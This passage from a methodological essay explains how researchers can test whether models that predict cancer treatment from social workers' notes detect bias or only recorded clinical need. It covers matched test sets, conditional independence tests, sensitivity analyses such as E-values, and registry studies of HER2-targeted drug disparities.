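| How the images without fractures were chosen | AUROC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
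| Matched on age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Matched on these and on hospital process, such as scanner, department and order priority | 0.52 |

The last figure has a 95% range of 0.46 to 0.58, so the model did no better than guessing. Almost all of its apparent predictive ability had come from the patients' traits and the hospital's routines.

Badgeley and colleagues then repeated the test on a model that William Gale and colleagues had built in Adelaide. It scored 0.99 on both randomly chosen and fully matched images.

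The Adelaide model still succeeded on matched cases, so matching does not make the task impossible for every model. The New York result alone could not rule that out. The Adelaide model had twice as many training images, a higher fracture rate to learn from, and a much higher-resolution view of the hip joint. The comparison slightly favors the Adelaide model because its data offered fewer variables to match on.

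Hip X-rays can plainly reveal fractures, so the 0.52 reflects the limits of the New York model and its shrunken images rather than a lack of information in X-rays.

For treatment prediction, researchers would pair each untreated woman with a treated woman who has the same receptor status, HER2 status and stage, and is similar in age and other illnesses. If the model's AUROC stayed near 0.72 among these matched patients, recorded need could not be the main explanation for its accuracy. If the AUROC fell to 0.5, the model had mostly been detecting need, though a new model trained on the matched patients might still find social information in the notes that predicts treatment.

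The result depends heavily on which variables researchers match on. Matching on age and sex barely changed the hip model's score, so researchers who stopped there would have concluded that the model was detecting fractures when it was not detecting them at all. Researchers who matched breast cancer patients only on age could make the same mistake.

Scanners and order priority get in the way of detecting fractures, but insurance and referral may be part of the disparity that researchers studying treatment want to find. Those researchers could therefore match in stages, starting with clinical need, then adding the number of notes and length of follow-up, and only then insurance and referral. If the score fell sharply at the insurance stage, someone who counts insurance as part of the disparity would regard the earlier score as evidence of that disparity.

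Matching can also discard most of the data. The fair clinic has 1,050 untreated patients: 150 who need the drug and 900 who don't. Only 100 patients without need received it, so 800 of the untreated patients have no treated patient to be matched with. The matched test would depend heavily on patients whose treatment didn't follow their need, and they may be unusual in ways the records don't show.

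### Added accuracy

Another approach is to keep every patient and train two models, one on clinical variables alone and one on the same variables plus the text, then compare their AUROCs on the same test patients. If adding the text does not improve the AUROC, the clinical variables probably already contained whatever the text contains about treatment. Badgeley and colleagues also found an example of this, in which the hospital process variables alone predicted fractures with an AUROC of 0.89 and adding the X-ray did not improve the result.

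The comparison is fair only if the clinical model is good. Aromatase inhibitors suit receptor-positive women who are past menopause, so the model has to combine receptor status and age. If it just adds separate points for each, it will miss part of the rule, and notes about grandchildren could then improve the prediction by making up for that flaw.

A small gain can also hide serious mistreatment. Suppose 700 of a clinic's 1,000 patients need a drug. Twenty of those 700 live in unstable housing, and the clinic treats only half of them, compared with 90% of the other 680. It also gives the drug to 30 of the 300 patients who don't need it, regardless of their housing.

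| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Need the drug, stable housing | 612 | 68 |
| Need the drug, unstable housing | 10 | 10 |
| Don't need the drug | 30 | 270 |

A model that predicts prescriptions only from whether each patient needs the drug has an AUROC of 0.865. If it can also identify from the notes exactly which of the patients with need live in unstable housing, the AUROC rises to 0.877. This gain of 0.012 looks trivial, and it would be hard to distinguish from chance in a test set of 250.

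The gain is small because knowing about housing changes the ranking in only 6,800 (3%) of the 226,896 pairs of one treated and one untreated patient.

Researchers can avoid this by looking at the group directly. The clinical model would give each of the 20 women an 89% chance of treatment, so about 18 would be expected to receive the drug, but only 10 did. Free text doesn't come with predefined groups, so researchers could sort patients by how much the text lowers their predicted chance of treatment, then compare the clinical model's expected treatment rate with the actual rate among those with the largest drops. They would have to use patients the model had not been trained on.

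*Write It Like You See It* simulated a racially biased treatment and gave a model each patient's clinical condition as well as the nursing notes. The model still reproduced part of the bias. Including clinical need therefore doesn't prevent a model from learning a bias from the text, which is a further reason to look at gaps directly.

### Conditional independence tests

A gain in AUROC depends on which two models the researchers happened to compare. A conditional independence test is aimed at the claim itself. Its null hypothesis is that treatment *T* is independent of the text *W* given need *N*:

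*T* ⊥ *W* | *N*.

The null hypothesis is that once a patient's need is known, the notes do not help predict whether she will be treated. If researchers can reject it, the notes contain information about treatment beyond what measured need explains.

The test is easy when clinical need falls into a few categories. Researchers take women with the same receptor status and stage, shuffle the model's scores among them thousands of times, and count how often the shuffled scores predict treatment as well as the real ones. But adding categories quickly leaves few patients in each group. Two hormone receptor results, two HER2 results, four stages and five age bands make 80 groups, which would average 31 patients each in the UCSF cohort and three in a test set of 250.

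Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, propose a test that doesn't require such groups. Applied to treatment prediction, it would work as follows:

1. Predict each patient's text score from her clinical need, and subtract the prediction from her actual score. The remainder is called a residual.
2. Predict her treatment (1 or 0) from her need, and subtract in the same way.
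3. Multiply her two residuals to get *R*.
4. Calculate √*n* × (average of *R*) / (standard deviation of *R*) over all *n* patients.

Suppose women with a certain level of need have a 90% chance of getting the drug and an average text score of 0.75. One of them goes untreated and has a score of 0.5. Her residuals are −0.9 and −0.25, and their product is +0.225. If women who unexpectedly miss out on the drug also tend to have unexpectedly low scores, the average product is clearly positive. If the scores are unrelated to who misses out, positive and negative products cancel. The result in step 4 then approximately follows a standard normal distribution and falls outside ±1.96 only about 5% of the time.

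The text scores must come from a model trained on other patients. The two predictions from need must also be reasonably accurate, but they don't have to be perfect, because their errors are multiplied together. If each is typically off by 0.1, the resulting bias in the average product is at most about 0.01.

The test relies on an average, so it can miss effects that run in opposite directions. Suppose doctors undertreat women in hardship when the disease is at an early stage and overtreat them when it is advanced. The negative and positive products could cancel, and the test would detect nothing even though hardship affects treatment at both stages. Shah and Peters describe a version that handles many variables at once and uses the largest result. With it, researchers could include the text score separately for each stage, which would expose this pattern.

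### Why no test works in every case

Shah and Peters also prove a limit on every such test when need is measured on a continuous scale. If the test keeps its false alarm rate at or below 5% in every situation where the null hypothesis is true, it will detect a real dependence at most 5% of the time, whatever the dependence and however large the sample.

The proof works by hiding one variable inside another. If a clinic recorded each woman's age to many decimal places, and the last few digits happened to encode whether she had housing trouble, a doctor who responded to housing trouble would formally be responding to age. The null hypothesis would be true, but the data would look almost exactly like data from a second clinic where housing trouble matters and the last digits of age mean nothing. A test that must never give a false positive at the first clinic therefore can't detect the effect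 of housing trouble at the second.

Oncologists surely don't prescribe by the ninth decimal of a patient's age, but ruling that out requires an assumption, for instance that the chance of treatment changes smoothly with age. Testing whether notes and prescriptions are independent, without holding need fixed, requires no such assumption, because shuffling the notes among all patients always gives a valid test. It was therefore easier to show that the UCSF notes and prescriptions are related than it is to show that they are still related among women with the same need.

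### Testing a model for a known confounder

*Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022) offers two easily confused tests for a trained model. Only one of them tests the null hypothesis above.

The partial confounder test checks whether a model's predictions depend on a confounder once the true outcome is fixed. In the UCSF case, researchers could test whether the scores vary with age among treated women and, separately, among untreated women. They would estimate how age depends on treatment, generate many reshuffled sets of ages that preserve this relationship, and check whether the scores fit the real ages better than the reshuffled ones. If so, the scores depend on age in a way that treatment doesn't explain.

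The full confounder test checks whether the predictions are still related to the outcome once the confounder is fixed. To apply it to age, researchers would reshuffle the prescriptions among the women while preserving the relationship between prescriptions and age. If the model's scores fit the real prescriptions better than the reshuffled ones, age alone can't explain the model's accuracy.

At the fair clinic, where the notes contain only a phrase linked to need, the partial test should detect need and the full test should find nothing more. At a clinic where need and bias both affect prescriptions and leave traces in the notes, both tests should give positive results. A researcher who ran only the partial test there would see the confounding and might wrongly conclude that it fully explained the prediction.

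In Spisak's simulations with 1,000 cases, the partial test detected a confounder at least 94% of the time when it accounted for only about 4% of the variation in predictions. False alarms stayed at the intended rate unless the data were extremely skewed. Spisak also applied the test to models that predict from brain scans. One model for diagnosing autism used differences between imaging centres, even after the researchers applied a standard method for removing them from the data. Adjusting the input for a confounder therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will stop using it. *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?* (2026) uses both tests in the same field.

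### Where doctors have room to choose

All these checks are meant to remove the effect of clinical need. Researchers can also examine whether a gap between groups changes with how strongly the decision depends on the medical facts. If a patient is obviously in danger, almost any doctor will act, whatever they think of her, so bias should have more influence when the facts leave room for judgement.

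*Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients* (Coggan, Bischops and colleagues, 2025) examined 339,400 visits to the emergency department of a Boston children's hospital. The hospital admitted the child after 25.5% of visits by White patients, 12.5% of visits by Black patients and 12.2% of visits by Hispanic patients. The researchers then paired visits with similar propensity scores, which were based on about 300 variables, including the child's complaint, vital signs, diagnoses and insurance.

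| Odds of admission relative to White patients | Black patients | Hispanic patients |
|---|---|---|
| Without adjustment | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Adjusted for the patient's background and history | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Also adjusted for the details of the visit | 0.77 | 0.80 |

More than half of the original racial gap disappeared, but a substantial gap remained. It was widest among children with normal vital signs and shrank as heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen level became more abnormal. Weight was an exception, because the gaps were larger among children whose weight was unusual for their age. Coggan and colleagues suggest that clinicians' subjective impressions of how a patient looks may affect borderline cases.

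This gradient is suggestive, but unrecorded need could also produce it. A child with a dangerously low oxygen level will be admitted for that alone. When the vital signs are normal, doctors rely on other things, such as a tender abdomen or a complicated history, which may be missing from the data. Discretion and unrecorded need tend to be greatest in the same patients, so we can't tell from the gradient which one is responsible. Following up the children who were sent home would help distinguish them.

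The adjusted figures could also understate the disparity. They hold fixed the urgency score that staff assign on arrival, so they leave out any unfairness in how staff assigned it. Black patients had lower odds of receiving the second most urgent score than similar White patients (odds ratio 0.70). Among patients who received that score, Black patients also had lower odds of admission (0.86).

Admission was also highly predictable despite the gap. A model trained on the hospital's data had an AUROC of 0.92 at the start of a visit and 0.97 by the end.

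A breast cancer study could look for a similar gradient by comparing clear-cut treatment decisions, such as giving hormone-blocking drugs for strongly receptor-positive tumours, with the kind the St. Gallen experts have to vote on. If social text improved predictions mainly for the contested decisions, that would fit the idea that circumstances sway doctors when the evidence is inconclusive. Patients' own preferences probably matter more in those decisions too, so researchers would need a record of what each woman was offered.

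### Switching a characteristic inside a model

Researchers can use a model that predicts treatment for a thought experiment. They change "public insurance" to "private insurance" in a patient's record, leave everything else the same, and see how much the prediction changes.

In *Subgroup identification of disparities in buprenorphine discontinuation in opioid-use disorder*, Zhang, Jaimes-Buitron and colleagues (2026) used insurance claims covering 303,528 episodes of treatment for opioid addiction. They trained a model to predict whether patients would stop taking buprenorphine within 180 days, as they did in 71% of episodes. The study is therefore about staying on a drug rather than being prescribed it. The researchers switched one characteristic at a time and looked for the groups in which the switch changed the prediction most. Switching sex had little effect overall. Switching from public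 to private insurance raised the predicted risk of stopping by 7.8 percentage points among patients aged 45 to 85 who had recent outpatient visits and lived outside the Midwest.

The method, called Virtual Twins, comes from randomized trials, where the switch has a causal meaning. Nobody assigns insurance at random, and people with different insurance differ in many ways that may be missing from a model's data.

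Suppose patients who live near a clinic have a 90% chance of treatment and those who live far away have a 60% chance, whatever their insurance. If 70% of privately insured patients live nearby but only 40% of the others do, the treatment rates are 81% and 72%. A model that has data on insurance but not distance will raise a patient's predicted chance of treatment by 9 percentage points when someone changes her record to private insurance, even though actually giving her private insurance would not change her chance of treatment.

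In the buprenorphine study, patients on Medicaid and patients with commercial insurance stopped treatment equally often, in 72% of episodes. The rate for public insurance was lower only because of Medicare, where it was 63%. Medicare mostly covers people over 65 and younger people with disabilities, so for a 50-year-old, switching from public to private insurance may partly mean switching from disabled to not disabled.

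Some of the other inputs also overlap with the outcome. The strongest predictor was the share of the first 90 days for which the patient had medication, which raised the best AUROC from 0.64 to 0.79. But someone who stops after 30 days can't have been covered for more than a third of that period, so this variable partly measures the outcome. Holding it fixed also removes any effect that insurance has through early missed doses. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measure of uncertainty for the differences they report.

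Switching a detail in a note reliably shows how the model behaves, which helps if a hospital plans to use it. For example, someone could change "lives with her husband" to "lives alone" in a UCSF note and see whether the model's score falls. This would be a better test than deleting keywords because the sentence would still be grammatical. But a lower score would show only that the model associates living alone with going untreated, not that oncologists respond to that sentence.

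### Checks on predictions from social text

Sun and colleagues did not hold clinical need fixed in any of these ways. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used matched test sets or a conditional independence test on treatment predictions from social workers' notes. The closest is Robitschek and colleagues' liver transplant study, which measured added accuracy and tried a form of restriction.

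They predicted the waiting list decision for all patients, and again for only those whom the psychosocial evaluation had recommended for a transplant. In the recommended group, the AUROC was 0.589 with clinical variables alone, 0.641 with social and psychological factors alone, and 0.680 with both. Social factors therefore still predicted the hospital's decision among patients who had already passed the assessment of those factors.

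Restricting the analysis to recommended patients left a group nearly as varied as the original one, because 93% of patients received a recommendation. Some recommendations were also provisional, so a recommended patient could still have to satisfy the committee about her caregiver or her drinking.

The same study shows why added accuracy does not measure bias. Adding the social and psychological factors to the other variables raised the AUROC for predicting the psychosocial recommendation itself from 0.494 to 0.876, but the evaluation is supposed to assess those factors.

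The clinical model was also limited to the severity of liver disease, liver cancer, body mass index and age. A committee deciding on major surgery will consider much else, such as the state of the patient's heart. If the evaluation notes reflect any of that, part of the gain from 0.589 to 0.680 comes from medical information.

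## What imperfect measures of need leave unsettled

Matched test sets, conditional independence tests and the other checks can hold fixed only the clinical need that is recorded. If some records are wrong or incomplete, patients with the same recorded need will still differ in their actual need. If a model can infer that difference from their notes, the notes will still predict treatment after the adjustment, even at a clinic where every decision is fair.

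### A fair clinic with an imperfect chart

The invented fair clinic shows how large this effect can be. Three-quarters of its patients need the drug, and doctors treat 95% of them and 10% of the others. The phrase "ride to chemotherapy" appears in the notes of 30% of patients who need the drug and 70% of those who don't, and it is related to treatment only through need.

Now suppose the doctors know what each patient needs, but the chart that researchers use is right about need for only 85% of patients, with errors falling at random. To keep the counts whole, let the clinic have 16,000 patients instead of 4,000. The chart correctly lists 10,200 of the 12,000 patients who need the drug, and wrongly lists 600 of the 4,000 who don't. Among these 10,800 patients:

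- Doctors treat 9,690 + 60 = 9,750 and leave 510 + 540 = 1,050 untreated.
- The phrase appears in the notes of 2,907 + 42 = 2,949 treated patients (30.2%) and 153 + 378 = 531 untreated patients (50.6%).
- The AUROC is ½ + (0.506 − 0.302)/2, or 0.60.

The chart lists the other 5,200 patients as not needing the drug, although 1,800 of them do:

- Doctors treat 1,710 + 340 = 2,050 and leave 90 + 3,060 = 3,150 untreated.
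- The phrase appears in the notes of 513 + 238 = 751 treated patients (36.6%) and 27 + 2,142 = 2,169 untreated patients (68.9%).
- The AUROC is ½ + (0.689 − 0.366)/2, or 0.66.

The AUROC was also 0.66 without any adjustment, so holding recorded need fixed made almost no difference in the second group. In the first group, 540 of the 1,050 untreated patients don't need the drug. The doctors were right to leave them untreated, and the phrase helps identify these patients.

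A better chart reduces the problem, but slowly:

| Share of patients whose need the chart records correctly | AUROC among those listed as needing the drug | AUROC among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 95% | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| 85% | 0.60 | 0.66 |

Adding more patients would not help, because a conditional independence test would only give stronger evidence that the notes predict treatment among patients with the same recorded need, which is true but has nothing to do with bias. A more capable language model would make the problem worse. If it could infer true need perfectly from the notes, its AUROC with the 85% chart would be 0.75 in the first group and 0.90 in the second.

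Receptor status is probably correct in more than 85% of charts. But the need for a targeted drug also depends on menopause, heart function, other illnesses and how well the patient tolerated earlier drugs, so a measure of need built from a few standard fields could easily be wrong for one patient in seven.

### The warning from studies of race and health

Epidemiologists call this leftover distortion residual confounding. The classic warning about it is Kaufman, Cooper and McGee's *Socioeconomic Status and Health in Blacks and Whites* (1997). Researchers comparing the health of Black and White people had been adjusting for income or education and suggesting that any remaining gap might be genetic. Kaufman and his co-authors used simulations and published examples to show that imperfect adjustment biases such studies towards finding an "independent" effect of race, and they considered the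 genetic conclusions generally unwarranted.

They identified four sources of the problem, most of which have a counterpart in measures of clinical need. Researchers may group a continuous quantity into a few categories, as cancer stage groups tumours of different sizes. They may also measure the quantity with error, use an area's average instead of the person's own value, or use an indicator that doesn't mean the same thing in both groups.

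Kaufman and colleagues criticized studies that treated the gap left after adjustment as biological. Someone who adjusts prescriptions for recorded need and attributes the remaining gap to bias makes the same kind of inference.

Dalal, Horng and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding*, give a formula for what an imperfect measure leaves behind in a linear regression. Applied to housing trouble and prescriptions, the false effect of housing trouble is

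γ × *V* × *b* / *r*.

Here γ is the effect of true severity on the chance of a prescription, and *V* is the variance of the chart's errors in recording severity. The slope *b* is how much more common housing trouble becomes with each additional point of recorded severity, and *r* is the variance in housing trouble that recorded severity leaves unexplained.

Suppose each point of true severity lowers the chance of a prescription by 10 percentage points, *V* is 0.5, *b* is 0.05 and *r* is 0.18. Housing trouble will then appear to lower the chance of a prescription by 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.05 / 0.18, or 1.4 percentage points, even though it has no effect. If the link between housing trouble and recorded severity is twice as strong (*b* = 0.10, *r* = 0.17), the false effect roughly doubles, to 2.9 percentage points.

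So a study is most exposed to this error when the circumstance it examines is closely correlated with illness. Dalal and colleagues show a similar problem with smoking. In American survey data, a model using age, race, education and poverty predicted who smoked with a c-statistic of 0.61 for men and 0.65 for women in 1971–1974, and about 0.70 for both in 2015–16. They conclude that estimates of smoking's effect on lung cancer from recent data are more vulnerable to hidden differences between rich and poor than those from fifty years ago.

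The formula assumes that, among equally sick patients, errors in the chart are unrelated to unstable housing. That is doubtful if patients in unstable housing see doctors less often and have fewer tests.

### When the records of need are biased

Random errors in patients' charts can make fair decisions look biased. But if doctors test and diagnose some groups less than others, adjusting for recorded need can hide a disparity.

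Genetic testing for breast cancer is an example. *Current Challenges and Disparities in the Delivery of Equitable Breast Cancer Care* reviews a 2017 study of 1,622 women in Florida diagnosed with breast cancer at 50 or younger. Only 37% of the Black women had discussed genetic testing with a healthcare provider, compared with 86% of the non-Hispanic White women. Testing had been completed by 36% of the Black women and 65% of the non-Hispanic White women. The test finds BRCA mutations, which help determine whether a patient is suited to a PARP inhibitor, a type of targeted drug.

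Suppose a health system cares for 1,000 Black and 1,000 White women. In each group, 100 women have a BRCA mutation and should get a PARP inhibitor. Doctors test at the Florida rates, regardless of who carries a mutation, and prescribe the drug to every woman who tests positive.

| | Black women | White women |
|---|---|---|
| Have a mutation | 100 | 100 |
| Have a mutation on record | 36 | 65 |
| Get the drug | 36 | 65 |
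| Treatment rate among those with a mutation on record | 100% | 100% |
| Treatment rate among those with a mutation | 36% | 65% |

Adjusting for recorded mutations will show no gap, because everyone with a recorded mutation gets the drug and no one else does. Yet among the women who need the drug, the gap is 29 percentage points. Giving untested women their own category doesn't solve the problem either, since it only compares them with each other. Researchers would have to study who gets tested as a separate outcome.

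The same can happen with social circumstances. In *Biomarker Testing Disparities in Metastatic Colorectal Cancer*, Sabbagh, Herrán and colleagues (2024) found that, among 41,061 patients, those living in areas with less education were less likely to have two tests that guide treatment. *Disparities in Thoracic Oncology Patients* reports that uninsured and Medicaid patients with lung cancer get less tumour profiling and are then less likely to get targeted drugs.

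Even identical entries may mean different things. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) found that the quality of recorded family history of colorectal cancer varied by race. A blank entry can mean that no relative had the disease, or that nobody asked. Adding race to a risk model improved its predictions and raised the share of Black participants in the high-risk group.

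Past healthcare use is a particularly risky measure of a patient's need. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* cites a 2019 study of an algorithm that relied on this measure. The algorithm understated the need of Black patients, who had used less care largely because they faced barriers to getting it.

Racial gaps in testing vary a lot, and which group is tested more often also varies. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, matched Black and White emergency patients at two hospitals on age, sex, complaint and urgency score. At the Boston hospital, 61.3% of Black patients and 63.0% of White patients had a complete blood count. For troponin, which helps diagnose heart attacks, the rates were 19.3% for Black patients and 17.2% for White patients. These differences are small, but they can still distort what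 an AI model learns, because many models treat an untested patient as having a normal result.

Evidence on tumour genomic testing is also mixed. *Association of Race and Ethnicity with Genomic Testing*, a study of more than 3,400 patients with stage IV cancer in North Carolina, found lower testing rates among Black breast cancer patients only in the earlier years it covered. It cites a national dataset with no such gap between Black and White breast cancer patients.

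For the UCSF question, the reliability of recorded need depends on the drug. Laboratories test nearly every breast tumour for hormone receptors, so records of who needs tamoxifen should be fairly similar in accuracy across patient groups. Records of who needs a PARP inhibitor are much less reliable. A study that groups both drugs as "targeted therapy" could overstate bias for one and miss it for the other.

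### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

Researchers can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong a factor missing from their data would have to be to explain their result. In a famous early use, a 1959 paper by Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed that any hidden factor that could explain the link between smoking and lung cancer would have to be implausibly strong.

A sensitivity analysis has to start from the estimated effect of a specific factor. An AUROC of 0.721 can't serve as that estimate because it has no direction and doesn't separate the contribution of housing from that of family support or a mention of hospice. Researchers working with social work notes would first have to choose a circumstance, identify the patients it applies to, and estimate how much less often those patients get the drug after adjusting for recorded need. Robitschek and colleagues did roughly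 this for liver transplants.

Suppose a study of this kind finds that 78% of women in stable housing get a drug, compared with 60% of women in unstable housing who have the same recorded need. The risk ratio (RR) is 78/60, or 1.3. Inoue, Sakamaki and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, explain how to turn it into an E-value:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

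For a risk ratio of 1.3, the formula gives 1.3 + √(1.3 × 0.3), or about 1.9. To explain the whole gap, a hidden factor would need a risk ratio of at least 1.9 with both housing and treatment, after adjustment for the recorded variables. A ratio below 1 must be inverted before using the formula.

A factor with a weaker link to housing can still explain the gap if its link to treatment is stronger. If the ratios for these two links are *a* and *c*, the most bias the factor can produce is *ac*/(*a* + *c* − 1). At the fair clinic, patients who needed the drug were 9.5 times as likely to get it as patients who didn't (95% against 10%). A hidden factor with that strong a link to treatment could explain the gap if it were only about 1.35 times as common among women in stable housing. An E-value of 1.9 is therefore reassuring if researchers have measured receptor status well, but offers almost no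 reassurance if they haven't measured it.

The E-value also depends on whether researchers count the women who receive the drug or those who go without it. The share who go without it is 22% in stable housing and 40% in unstable housing, a ratio of 1.8 with an E-value of about 3.0. The shares who receive it are 78% and 60%, a ratio of 1.3 with an E-value of about 1.9. Both E-values are correct, but a researcher comparing a hidden factor with a measured one has to use the same outcome for both. Odds ratios for common outcomes also need a correction. When 15% or more of people have the outcome, Inoue and colleagues take the square root of the odds ratio before calculating the E-value.

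Their own example is the link between low income and death among 1,461 Americans followed from 1971 to 1992. The risk ratio was 1.27 (95% range 1.03 to 1.58). The E-value was 1.86 for this estimate but only 1.21 for the lower end of the range, so a much weaker hidden factor would be enough to make the result compatible with no effect.

### Comparing hidden severity with measured stage

Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, propose a similar measure for linear regression, the robustness value. It is the share of the remaining variation that a hidden factor would have to explain, in both the exposure and the outcome, to reduce the estimated effect to zero. "Remaining" means after the recorded variables have explained what they can. The calculation needs only the estimate's *t*-value (the estimate divided by its standard error) and the degrees of freedom, which are roughly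 the number of patients minus the number of variables. With *f*² = *t*²/(degrees of freedom),

robustness value = ½(√(*f*⁴ + 4*f*²) − *f*²).

Suppose the 18-point housing gap has a standard error of 4.5 points and 2,400 degrees of freedom. Then *t* is 4, *f*² is 16/2,400, or 0.0067, and the robustness value is 7.8%. A hidden factor that explains less than 7.8% of the remaining variation in both housing trouble and prescriptions can't account for the whole gap.

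It's hard to judge whether 7.8% is a lot, so researchers can compare the hidden factor with one they have measured. For breast cancer, the obvious choice is stage. Suppose recorded stage explains 2% of the remaining variation in housing trouble and 10% of the remaining variation in prescriptions. By Cinelli and Hazlett's formulas, hidden severity as strong as stage could reduce the 18-point gap to about 7 points, and hidden severity twice as strong could eliminate it. Oncologists can then sensibly discuss whether the records could have missed something twice as important as stage.

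Researchers shouldn't plug in the 2% and 10% directly. Cinelli and Hazlett show that this informal shortcut can mislead, because the hidden factor distorts the apparent strength of the measured one.

The result of a sensitivity analysis can depend heavily on which measured variable a hidden factor is compared with. In *sensemakr*, Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett analyse a survey of 1,276 refugees from Darfur, in which people injured in attacks on their villages held more favourable attitudes to peace. The robustness value was 13.9%. A hidden factor three times as strong as the respondent's sex would have cut the estimated effect from 0.097 to 0.03, but one only a fifth as strong as the respondent's village would have reversed its direction. Cinelli and colleagues argue that such a factor is unlikely within a village, but their argument relies on knowledge of how the attacks happened, which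 a formula cannot supply. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) likewise notes that these measures usually require direct judgements about how large a bias is plausible.

The robustness value can also miss signs of error. Dalal and colleagues built two artificial studies with similar effects and robustness values of 0.83 and 0.84, even though the recorded stand-in for the hidden factor predicted the exposure much more strongly in one of them. That stronger prediction raises the risk of a larger leftover error under their formula.

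Another problem arises when the circumstance describes a neighbourhood, as a postcode's poverty score does. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) shows that, in this case, equal percentages for exposure and outcome don't mean equally strong confounding. The paper's reassurance about benchmarks applies to variables measured for the whole group, not to a patient's stage.

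### Using the notes as a control for need

When measures of need are missing, some researchers look for them in clinical notes. Wyss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural language processing for scalable feature engineering and ultra-high-dimensional confounding adjustment*, linked Medicare claims to medical records from the Boston area. They compared pairs of treatments in three groups of patients and turned notes from the year before treatment into thousands of variables, such as whether a certain word or pair of words appeared.

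Adding these variables improved the prediction of who got which treatment. When the researchers adjusted only for coded data, the content of the notes still differed considerably between treatment groups. As in the UCSF study, the notes held information about treatment that the standard fields lacked. Sun and colleagues interpreted such information as a sign of unequal treatment, while Wyss and colleagues interpreted it as a sign of patients' illnesses and used it to remove confounding.

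Comparisons with outside evidence give the researchers' interpretation some support. Trials suggest that high doses of a common ulcer drug cause no more bleeding than low doses, so the hazard ratio should be near 1. The unadjusted ratio was 2.77, because patients with worse ulcers got higher doses. Adjusting for both coded data and word variables from the notes lowered it to 1.38, with a 95% range of 0.95 to 1.97, but much of the improvement came from the coded data. Adding the notes moved the estimate further in the expected direction in two of the three comparisons and made no difference in the other. The researchers describe the benefit as modest.

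Adjusting for many recorded variables can help correct for a confounder that was not recorded. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Adjusting for Indirectly Measured Confounding Using Large-Scale Propensity Score*, discuss earlier studies of blood pressure drugs that adjusted for about 60,000 variables. Most of the databases had no blood pressure readings. In the one that did, adjusting for the other variables made the treatment groups nearly equal in blood pressure. In theory, this method removes all the bias only if the recorded variables exactly determine the missing one, a condition they call pinpointability. In their simulations, the adjustment worked less well as the data departed further from this condition.

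Social work notes certainly don't determine severity exactly. *Proximal Causal Inference With Text Data* offers a way to work with imperfect traces. Suppose researchers want to adjust for an unrecorded heart condition. They take two notes written before treatment by different staff, such as a nursing note and a heart scan report, and ask a different language model to guess from each whether the patient has the condition. Then they proceed in two steps:

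1. Predict the guess from one note using the guess from the other, the treatment and the recorded variables.
2. Estimate the treatment's effect on the outcome, adjusting for that prediction in place of either guess.

If the two notes are related only through the heart condition and the recorded variables, their errors are independent. The prediction in step 1 then keeps what the notes share and drops the errors specific to each. Adjusting directly for a single guess leaves bias, for the same reason the 85% chart did.

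*Proximal Causal Inference With Text Data* tests this on artificial data with a true effect of 1.3. The estimates were 1.30 and 1.34 when the two guesses came from separate notes, and 1.43 and 1.41 when both came from one note. The method also checks the odds ratio between the two guesses. A ratio near 1 suggests that the guesses are uninformative, and a high ratio suggests that the notes share something besides the condition. In one experiment with real clinical notes, the check failed and the researchers found a patient whose lung cancer had influenced both notes. They set the cut-off for "too high" at 2, which is a judgement.

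The method makes further assumptions that would be hard to defend in a study of housing and cancer drugs. One guess must not depend on the exposure once the true condition and the recorded variables are held fixed. This may not hold when the exposure is housing trouble, because a nurse may describe the same breathlessness differently in a woman who sleeps in a shelter. The notes must also serve only as a record. That assumption fails if an oncologist reads the social worker's note before prescribing, because the note then affects the decision.

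Adjusting for need can also remove the disparity along with the confounding. If researchers adjust for everything in the social work notes, they adjust for housing too, and any effect of housing on prescriptions will disappear from their estimate. It would be safer to take circumstances such as housing from the social work notes and measures of need from pathology reports and scans, which are less likely to mention where a patient lives.

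## What studies with stage and receptor data find about breast cancer treatment

US cancer registries collect much of what the UCSF study lacked, including each patient's stage, receptor status and date of diagnosis. Researchers can link these records to insurance claims, identify the women who should get a particular drug, and compare how many in each group got it. Some clinic and hospital records allow the same comparison. Such studies have found disparities for some drugs, groups and years, but not for others.

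### HER2-targeted drugs

The main US registry network, SEER, has recorded HER2 status only since 2010. Early studies of racial differences in who received the HER2-targeted drug trastuzumab were inconsistent. Krishnamurthy, Jazowski and colleagues (2025), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Receipt of ERBB2-Targeted Therapy for Breast Cancer*, cite two studies in which Black Medicare patients were less likely than White ones to get the drug. Two other studies they cite found no significant difference, one among Medicare patients and one in a network of cancer centres.

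They then followed 12,765 Medicare patients aged 66 or over, using registry records linked to insurance claims. All had HER2-positive cancer that had not spread to distant parts of the body, and lived for at least a year after diagnosis. Patients counted as treated if they had at least one claim for a HER2-targeted drug in that first year. The ratios below compare each group's chance of treatment with that of White patients, adjusted for age, stage, hormone receptor status, other illnesses and region.

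| Year of diagnosis | White | Black | Hispanic | Black–White ratio (95% range) | Hispanic–White ratio (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | 42.5% | 36.5% | 32.5% | 0.81 (0.68–0.97) | 0.75 (0.62–0.92) |
| 2018–19 | 63.9% | 63.9% | 70.3% | 0.97 (0.87–1.08) | 1.05 (0.95–1.16) |
| All years | 54.7% | 51.3% | 50.5% | 0.93 (0.87–0.98) | 0.88 (0.82–0.93) |

The gaps were statistically significant in 2010–11 but not in 2018–19, which alone doesn't prove that they narrowed. Judging from the published ranges, the ratio rose by about three standard errors for Hispanic patients, which is strong evidence of a change, and by about 1.7 for Black patients, which could be chance.

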